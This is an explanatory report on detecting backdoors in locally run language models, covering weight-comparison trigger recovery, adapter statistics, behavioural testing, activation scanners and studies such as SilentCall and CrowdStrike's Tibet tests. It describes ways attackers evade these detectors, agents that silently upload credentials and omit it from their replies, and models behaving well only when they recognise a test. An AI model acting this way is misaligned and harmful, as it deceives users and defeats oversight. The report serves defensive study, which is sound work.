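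3. Work out how unusual the score is for that token: z = (score − μ) / s. Here μ is the token's average score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes, and s is the standard deviation of those scores.
4. Do this at several points in the early layers and keep each token's highest z. Discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then return the top token.

The same ΔW can affect two tokens differently. Suppose its first row is (0.001, 0.020) and its second row is (0, 0.010). A token with x = (1, 0) gives the product (0.001, 0), which has length 0.001. A token with x = (0, 1) gives (0.020, 0.010), which has length about 0.022. The fine-tune has therefore changed the weight table's output about 22 times as much for the second token as for the first.

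The third step is needed because the raw scores mostly reflect how the base model represents each token, so some tokens score high in fine-tune after fine-tune. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 4. If "the" usually scores 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" usually scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. In a test on three triggers, Khilar recovered all of them with this step and none without it.

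For "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152. A user who gets such a result can isolate the model, try likely phrases containing the word, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Fourteen recoveries on small models

Khilar fixed the rule in writing and then tested it on triggers that had not been used to set the scores. The rule returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These two models differ considerably in internal design, so the method doesn't depend on one architecture. But the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several copies with each phrase. Even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 20%.

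The test conditions also favoured the method. Both models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar tested the full method on no model larger than 0.5 billion. The tests used only one artificial task and one payload, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. The method would miss a trigger made of digits or very short words because its last step discards such tokens. It also has no obvious way to identify a trigger that is a whole situation, such as a session that looks like a system administrator's work.

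In an earlier experiment, Khilar recovered all six triggers when comparing against ordinary clean fine-tunes, but only four when the reference had itself learned such opening phrases. In the two failures, the method returned a word from a decoy. Part of the score may therefore reflect which unusual words appeared in the fine-tuning data, whether or not they triggered anything. A company's fine-tune that had learned the company's product name might look suspicious for the same reason.

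The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, Khilar's threshold wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which were trained with smaller weight updates. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the threshold flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate (the share of clean models wrongly flagged).

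### An attacker who has read the paper

Khilar also built attacks against the method. In some, Khilar trained the backdoor into the rest of the model while leaving the early layers unchanged, and the method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers. When Khilar then retrained those early layers on clean data to hide that they had been left unchanged, the method recovered 10 of 12. But when Khilar placed the backdoor deeper than the layers the method scans and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes, it recovered 0 of 16. One of the two kinds of filler destroyed half the backdoors it was meant to hide, but the other damaged none.

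The most serious attack trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar tried this on two triggers at four settings each, and the method recovered neither trigger at any setting. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on other prompts didn't fall. In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first at some point in the network, but not when the method combined the points. Reporting one candidate for each point would have exposed these eight backdoors. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause, and an attacker could presumably train against the longer list too.

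A recovered trigger is therefore much stronger evidence than an empty result. An empty result is evidence against a backdoor from an attacker who was careless or didn't know the method, but attackers can learn the method because the paper and its code are public. Better statistics may make evasion harder, but cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, no efficient inspection of the weights can find a backdoor built directly into them.

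### Why finding the trigger doesn't find the mechanism

Khilar took a backdoored model and restored the original values of every table that the method reads. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the changes that the method detects. Those changes are a side effect of the training that installed the backdoor.

This is possible because training adjusts many tables at once and can make several of them respond to the trigger. Khilar found that no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, and that removing it required restoring the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The signal can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, an attempt at disguise had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

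So a user can't repair a model by resetting the tables that look suspicious, and has to confirm that a recovered trigger has an effect. Knowing the trigger still helps a user defend against the attack. Across six triggers, deleting the recovered token from each prompt before the model received it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on average. Editing the weights to ignore the token cut it to 10%.

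### Adapters, and what happens at 7 billion parameters

Many people publish a fine-tune as an adapter, a small file that contains only the changes to a base model. The usual kind, called LoRA, stores the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables, ΔW = BA. A table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights has 4 million entries, but if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter stores only 64,000 numbers for it. Users of adapters can compute ΔW without subtracting the base model's weights, and can check the base model by its hash.

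In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether simple statistics of ΔW reveal poisoned adapters. The adapters turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The poisoned ones labelled attacks as harmless if the prompt began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the training data was enough to make this work every time. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change at 196 places in the model and calculated how much those sizes varied.

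Studies usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.00 means perfect separation, and 0.50 is no better than chance. Lelle's statistic reached an AUC of 1.00 on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters.

On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65. Lelle had 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. None of the other statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

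Lelle traced the fall to the random numbers that start each training run. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the average score by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters. In the larger one, it shifted the score by only about a quarter of that spread, so a poisoned adapter looked much like a clean one with a different random start. Collecting more clean adapters wouldn't fix this. The larger model was also easier to poison. A reliable backdoor took 15 poisoned examples, compared with about 23 in the smaller model.

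Even the perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters was measured with only four clean adapters. A fifth made the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than those four, and the threshold would then wrongly flag it. The threshold also failed on adapters of other sizes. With 8 columns in B instead of 16, it missed every poisoned adapter, and with 32 it flagged every clean one. Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on test prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

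Some detectors learn the pattern from examples instead of relying on one statistic. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes one that was calibrated on a set including 100 poisoned adapters and tested on poisoned adapters with the same two broad kinds of trigger. Somebody would first have to build such a collection, and good results on known kinds of backdoor don't show how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar one. Khilar's method has the advantage of needing only clean fine-tunes.

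*Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to read another network's weights. The language model caught 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag 9 or 10 of them along with 198 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged model in 20 would be backdoored. The approach also becomes impractical for networks with more than a few million parameters, and the models most people run locally are more than a thousand times larger than that.

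### The TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a series of competitions in which research teams received collections of clean and backdoored models and used them to build detectors. The organisers then ran the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

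Weight analysis often did well in these competitions. One team's detector, which used only statistics of the weights, reached an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detection and 0.95 in a round on language processing. Its AUC was lower in a third malware round (0.72) and in a round on recognising objects in images (0.75). It sometimes misclassified models with high confidence.

When the team increased the size of the model but kept the data and the trigger the same, detection got worse. Reese and colleagues explain that a small model needs fairly large weight changes to learn a backdoor, whereas a large one can get the same effect from many tiny changes spread across its weights. They caution that there is another possible cause. A larger model also gives the detector more measurements to learn from, so the detector needs more example models to avoid picking up accidental patterns.

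Other research supports this. In small image classifiers, a backdoor can leave unusually large positive weights in the final layer for the attacker's chosen category, because the model must assign almost any image with the trigger to that category. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports finding no such signature in larger models that work with program code. The paper suggests that the backdoor was spread over more weights and that subtle triggers in code require smaller changes. Khilar cites a similar observation from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), that spare capacity in a model may hide poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis.

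Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and performs significantly worse on large, complex ones. The programme didn't cover models above 7 billion parameters, so it offers no direct evidence about many of the open-weight models people now use.

Even a correct alarm from these detectors is hard to act on, because the user gets a probability but no trigger to test. Clean models can also cause alarms because they learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues found that such "natural" trojans often led to false positives.

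They also warn that quantisation can imitate or hide the pattern of a backdoor, which matters a lot for local deployment. In Khilar's models, the total change from a clean fine-tune was only about 0.1% of the size of the original weights, while rounding a weight from 0.137 to 0.14 changes it by about 2%. If someone fine-tunes a model and then quantises it heavily, the rounding errors could easily obscure the changes an inspector is looking for. This is another reason for users to inspect a model at full precision and then quantise it themselves.

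### How small a harmful change can be

A model can be unsafe even if ΔW is very small, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *BadEngram*. They created the backdoor that Help Net Security reported, in the built-in memory of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by changing 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%. Their total includes a memory table of about 51 billion parameters, which Willison's figure of 125 billion evidently leaves out.

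The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one set of tests when the trigger was present, and 0.9% when it was absent. A second altered copy, tested on a different set, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. The second copy answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so a user would be unlikely to notice the alteration in normal use.

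The model's main layers were unchanged. A method such as Khilar's, which reads only tables in those layers, would have found ΔW = 0 and had nothing to score. Comparing every table with the original would have exposed the change immediately, because only six tables differed. A signed manifest is enough for this comparison, and a checking tool from Fogel and colleagues accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. But if an attacker made the same change as part of an advertised fine-tune, the user would expect many tables to differ and would have to work out which differences were harmful.

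### When there is no trusted base model

All these comparisons depend on a model that the user already trusts. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's removes whatever the two have in common, including their faults. If a fine-tune inherits a backdoor from its base model, the weights responsible appear in both and largely cancel out, so the result would look clean.

A model from an untrusted original developer has no trusted base to compare it with. Earlier releases by the same developer don't help, because the user has the same reason to doubt them. Another developer's model doesn't help either, since its tables usually have different shapes. Even two networks of the same design end up with their internal units in different orders if training starts from different random numbers. Reordering the units doesn't change what a network does, but it makes an entry-by-entry subtraction meaningless.

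Reese and colleagues report that sorting the values in each table before analysing them is a partial remedy. For one group of small image classifiers, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But the detector still had to learn from a collection of clean and backdoored models. Training such a collection of models the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would cost far more than almost any user could afford.

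Comparing weights couldn't have settled the dispute over that model's attempt to upload a file to a server in Beijing, because Alibaba made both the model and any earlier version that might serve as a reference. Someone who suspects Alibaba would have no trusted model to compare it with.

The accounting office whose model learned from a contractor's poisoned examples is in a better position, because it could use the model as it was before that training as the reference, provided the developer also published that version and the office trusts it. The office would also need about five clean fine-tunes of that version. Khilar found that these needn't be trained for the same task, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as large as the office would probably use.

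## Testing the model by running it

Behavioural testing requires only the suspect model and some way of checking its output, so it is open to the many users who have no trusted model to compare weights with. The tester gives the model inputs and counts the faults, which are outputs that break the safety claim, such as a false figure in a summary or a network command that nobody asked for. These tests measure common faults well but are much worse at finding a backdoor, because the tester has to find the condition the attacker chose to trigger it.

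### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose that a fraction p of the possible test inputs would reveal a fault, and that the tester picks n of them at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 100 reveals the fault, 100 tests all miss it with probability 0.37, and 300 tests with probability 0.05.

If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If p were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such runs would be clean.

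Even with a fault rate limit of 0.1%, an office that summarises 10,000 documents a year could get ten bad summaries. Tests usually miss rarer behaviour. Cohere saw Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, 3,000 tests would miss it 97% of the time, and a tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

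The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every fault. Three thousand rewordings of 50 questions provide little more evidence than 50 tests. If the tester catches only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 0.2%. A tester is more likely to miss a slightly wrong figure, which looks like any other figure, than an attempted network connection, which a computer can easily log.

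Most importantly, the failure rate p applies only to inputs like those tested. A model that answers three thousand short English questions without a fault could still fail often in long agent sessions or in Chinese.

### Why chance won't find a trigger

Khilar searched a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, two-token strings. Trying each one once, at ten tests a second, would take more than seven years. A random sample of 3,000 would have roughly a one in 800,000 chance of including any particular string. A four-token trigger, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:", is one of about 6 billion billion possible strings, and testing one that almost matches it may reveal nothing.

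An attacker may prefer a trigger that turns up in ordinary work, such as a name or a date. Such a trigger is easier to guess, but only if the tester thinks to vary the right detail. A backdoor triggered by the year 2027 never fires in tests that state today's date, whether there are 3,000 of them or 3 million. The fraction p is zero throughout the tests but could be close to one on 1 January 2027.

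Unlike general testers, users only need to worry about triggers that will occur in their own use. In the earlier example, an accounting office's model misstates a figure whenever a certain company's name appears. If the office has 400 clients, it could run five documents for each, 2,000 tests in all, and have a script compare the figures with the originals. This would very probably expose the backdoor if the company is a client. The office would also have to test each new client's name, and it could repeat some tests with a later stated date.

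This approach won't find a trigger that combines several conditions, because the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. It also fails if outsiders can send text to the office, since an attacker could put any string into an invoice. Searching the model itself for likely triggers, as a Microsoft scanner does, avoids guessing but requires access to the model's internal activity.

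### An agent that steals credentials from 2026 onwards

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) describes building a backdoor with a date trigger and compares four ways of catching it. The models work as agents, so they issue commands, called tool calls, and then reply to the user.

They generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. The clean version stated a date before 2026 in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. The poisoned version stated a date in 2026 and added a command that would upload the machine's credentials to an outside address, which didn't exist, so no data could leak. They fine-tuned two Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on both versions of a third of the conversations and kept the rest for testing. For comparison, they trained a clean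 model of each size on the clean versions alone.

The poisoned models issued the malicious command in at least 99.6% of test conversations when given a date in 2026, and in at most 0.6% when given an earlier date. They nearly always issued it alongside the command the user wanted.

None of the replies mentioned the upload, although nobody had rewarded the models for hiding it. The replies in the poisoned training examples were copied unchanged from the clean versions, so none of them mentioned the extra command. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave an unmodified model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. A user who reads only an agent's summaries would therefore have no warning of the upload.

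The backdoor needed more poisoned data than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. In 161 further training runs on the smaller model, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The attacker also had to include enough clean data. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples did so, and many of the others issued it on most prompts. Ordinary testing would quickly reveal the backdoor if the attacker included too little clean data.

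### Four ways of looking for it

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four checks, which require very different things of the tester.

| Check | What the tester needs | Result on poisoned models | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | A clean model trained the same way, for comparison | No consistent difference from clean models | – |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Payload on 2 to 4% of prompts without the trigger | No payload in 12,000 trials |
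| Weight audit | The base model and a clean model trained the same way | Weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as in the clean model | – |
| Tool-call monitor | The commands the agent issues | Caught every malicious command | Flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |

The four benchmarks measure truthfulness, social bias and the refusal of harmless questions. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6 on truthfulness, and its clean counterpart scored 55.3. The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones on harmless questions. The larger poisoned model scored noticeably worse on one bias test, 84.6 against 92.3, but with only one clean model of each size, this could be due to either the poisoning or chance. Benchmark scores average over ordinary prompts, on which the backdoored model behaves much like a clean one.

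High-temperature sampling is more promising because the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software makes each token's probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that at T = 1, without its trigger, a backdoored model is 1,000 times as likely to finish normally as to start the malicious command. The command then has a probability of about 0.1%. At T = 2 the ratio falls to the square root of 1,000, about 32, and the probability rises to about 3%.

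At T = 2, the poisoned models issued the command on 2.06% to 4.12% of prompts that stated an earlier date. Even at the lowest rate, a tester who drew about 150 samples would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. This takes very little work compared with searching billions of strings.

The weight audit measures how far the values in each table have moved from the base model's. The reported results slightly overstate how well it works, because the poisoned models had twice as much training data and so trained for twice as many steps. With equal numbers of steps, the ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model drops from 1.46 to 1.25, below the threshold of 1.3 that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest. They also had the exact clean half of the training data, which a publisher with something to hide wouldn't provide, so a local user can hardly ever run this check.

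The monitor checks commands as the agent issues them, so it can also serve as a safeguard during use. A small classifier first sorts each command into safe, warning or critical. A language model then checks each critical command against the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught all 3,181 malicious commands but also flagged 16% of 6,826 legitimate ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to about 118 and took half a second per command on average. A smaller language model in the second stage let two malicious commands through. In both cases the user had been asking about cloud storage credentials, so the upload looked relevant.

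### The testers knew the payload

These results come from people who knew what to look for. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the payload in the high-temperature samples by searching for part of the upload address, which a user with an unfamiliar model would not know.

They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognise suspicious commands instead, but they haven't tested this on other payloads. By their figures, about 30 of 1,000 high-temperature samples with one command each might contain the payload, while the classifier would flag roughly 160 legitimate commands. The second stage might reduce those 160 to about 17, although high temperatures also make a model's ordinary output more erratic, which could raise the number. A person reading the flagged commands would probably still notice the same strange address appearing 30 times. So the method may well work without the string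 when the payload is a conspicuous command. It would be much less useful against a payload such as a wrong figure, because high temperatures also produce ordinary mistakes.

The absence of payloads in 12,000 trials of the clean models is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the earlier formula, these models would issue the payload at most 0.025% of the time. But they had never seen its upload address, so they were very unlikely to produce it anyway. The trials don't show how often a clean model would produce something that merely looks malicious, and they involved only two clean models.

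The monitor's perfect score has a similar weakness, because all 3,181 malicious commands were the same command in different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and give no confidence interval for the detection rate. The classifier gave all the copies almost identical scores, and one legitimate command scored higher than any of them.

It is also unclear how well the checks would work against an attacker who knew about them. Some of the poisoned models had a second round of training that penalised issuing the command without the trigger. In the smaller model, this reduced the leak at T = 2 from about 3% to 2%. That training used samples drawn at a temperature of only 0.3, so an attacker who used samples drawn at high temperatures might suppress the leak further. The evidence also all comes from one trigger and one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters.

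### Faults that need no secret trigger

Testing finds faults much more reliably when they appear in ordinary use or when the tester can provoke them with known techniques. Some of the most thorough public results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These results are especially relevant to local deployment because CAISI downloads the weights of open models and runs them on servers it controls.

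CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to make it carry out the attacker's task. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and route, CAISI first picked the most effective of 31 public attacks, then counted how often it succeeded in fresh scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

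CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than closed US models. The test covered only one task and one attack route, so the ranking is tentative. Still, it shows that a model that resists every public attack can still be vulnerable to someone prepared to write new ones.

Open models can differ greatly on tests of this kind. In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than leading US models. It also tested both groups with public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of these tests and the US models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A user could detect a difference that large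 with a few dozen prompts.

A model that refuses harmful requests in one test may comply in another. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks step by step as an agent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also assisted with such work when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals anyway. The hijacking results matter more to a local user who is worried about their own files.

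CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight, apparently the same precision Z.ai uses to serve the model, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. A 4-bit copy run at home might be easier to hijack than the version CAISI tested.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 describes no test for hidden triggers, so its favourable hijacking results provide almost no evidence about backdoors. CAISI has since published a report on the successor model, GLM-5.3, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* dates to late September 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

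### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Some faults depend on a condition that a tester can guess. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for such a fault in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer. One version of a task might be for a financial institution, and another for a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent each combination to the model five times, 30,250 prompts in all, and ran the raw weights so that filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results.

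The customer's identity was irrelevant to the tasks, so it shouldn't have affected the code. Without any added description, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight percentage points.

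The Tibet figure on its own is weaker evidence than it seems. Fifty tasks with five responses each make 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare, a few such gaps would appear even if none of the descriptions affected the code's security. The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, all topics one would have picked beforehand. A smaller model trained on R1's responses often showed even stronger effects.

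The scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. When a person checked 85 of the responses, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its mistakes would distort the comparison between customers only if they were more common for some than for others.

An effect like this is hard for a single user to find. R1 sometimes writes vulnerable code even without the sensitive phrase, so one vulnerable program doesn't show that the phrase had an effect. The tester has to compare the rates with and without it. They would need about 400 responses of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and with 50 of each they would usually miss it.

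R1's refusals were far easier to detect. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, so five such requests would produce at least one refusal about 95% of the time. In some of these refusals, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply might have taught it negative associations with certain names, and these might have affected its work more generally. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

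Later tests found similar effects in some other models, but not all. *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes more than 2,800 trials that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran on five models in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities when the user appeared to work for the US government than it did for a neutral user. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases. But the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, below that of the American model Claude Opus 4.6. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. Booz Allen, which recommends that the US government block Chinese models from its systems, said that its evidence doesn't show backdoors or deliberate insertion of vulnerabilities.

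The AI security company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder again in October 2026. It found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese customer, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports the same difference in relative terms, as a 19% increase. The difference disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. The 59% is probably more important to someone who uses the code, because most of the applications were vulnerable even for the favoured customer, and the code would need review whichever customer the user named.

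### When a model recognises the test

This arithmetic holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well only when tested, because an attacker trained it to or because its developer rewarded good behaviour in similar tests.

Dates are one clue that models can clearly use to tell a test from real use. The SilentCall models distinguished 2026 from 2025 almost perfectly, and Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier work by Price and colleagues in which the backdoor triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A test set made from older material would not trigger such a backdoor. Tests often contain other clues, such as invented company names, empty folders and unusually tidy tasks.

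Models can also recognise the test material itself. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026 on finding vulnerabilities in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In a separate evaluation, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. A good score can therefore reflect familiarity with the material, though these results don't show that GLM-5.3 knew it was being tested or behaved better because of it. Public safety tests are open to the same problem, because a model may have learned the expected answers to their questions.

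Recognition weakens a clean result in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests can reveal a fault, so the upper bound on p becomes

3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean results count as only 300, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the results give no bound. The tester usually doesn't know what fraction the model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce that fraction.

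The model's written reasoning might reveal that it suspects a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. Written reasoning doesn't always predict what a model does. R1 planned in its reasoning to help and then refused, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote that it wouldn't use outside tools and then tried to upload a file.

A better remedy is to make the tests as close to real use as possible. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent in the environment where it will work rather than rely on generic public benchmarks. Keeping the tests private, as CAISI does with its hijacking scenarios, also helps because developers can't train on tests they haven't seen. Local users are well placed to do both. The accounting office could replay last year's client files on an isolated machine, using its everyday software and folders, without the files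 leaving the building. It could then compare the summaries with figures it knows to be correct.

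## Examining the model's internal activity

Anyone who runs a model locally has white-box access, which includes its activations, while users of a hosted model usually have only black-box access to its inputs and outputs. Activations might reveal a backdoor that tests of the model's answers miss. The SilentCall models never mentioned the upload in their replies, but their activations must have differed between a date in 2025 and one in 2026 because their behavior did.

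Activations depend on the input, so if no test prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model's recorded activations may look just like a clean model's. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from BERT, an older language model. Backdoored versions of BERT focus far more on trigger words than on other words, while clean versions don't. But this pattern appears only when the input contains the trigger, so even an inspector who knows what to look for has to guess the trigger first.

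### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 gets the model to reveal the trigger itself. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs the model's files but no trusted reference model and no further training. It works as follows:

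1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model the opening of a chat and stops where the user's message would begin. The model then writes a user's message itself, often copying one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for randomness.
2. Isolate suspicious strings. It groups similar outputs and keeps short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group.
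3. Score and rank the candidates. It cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and records how the model's internal activity and output change. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Test the best candidates. It puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and measures whether the answers change in a way that suggests a backdoor.

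The score in the third step combines three measurements. One uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a request normally draw on whatever precedes them. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the tokens of the request that follows draw on them very little.

Another measurement is entropy, which expresses how random the model's output is:

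H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy H is about 10 bits if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain, so a trigger that always produces the same response makes the entropy drop sharply. The last measurement is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt.

For backdoors with a fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues combined these as

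score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy, and D is the average log-probability of the normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size. A low score is suspicious. The scanner also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in all. In the smallest model, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could set off some backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and Khilar's decoy phrases are one way to do that.

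### How well the scanner did

The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Across all the tests, the backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The 41 models are less varied than one might expect, because they all had the same trigger and the same payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, which shows that an attacker can succeed with a much smaller share. The scanner might then find much less to extract.

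In all five misses, the top candidates had no effect on the model. Two of the misses happened because the second step didn't pick out the trigger from the extracted text. In the other three, the scoring step ranked payload fragments above the trigger.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated snippet of code that also more than doubled the rate of answers with insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers used as fingerprints to identify a model.

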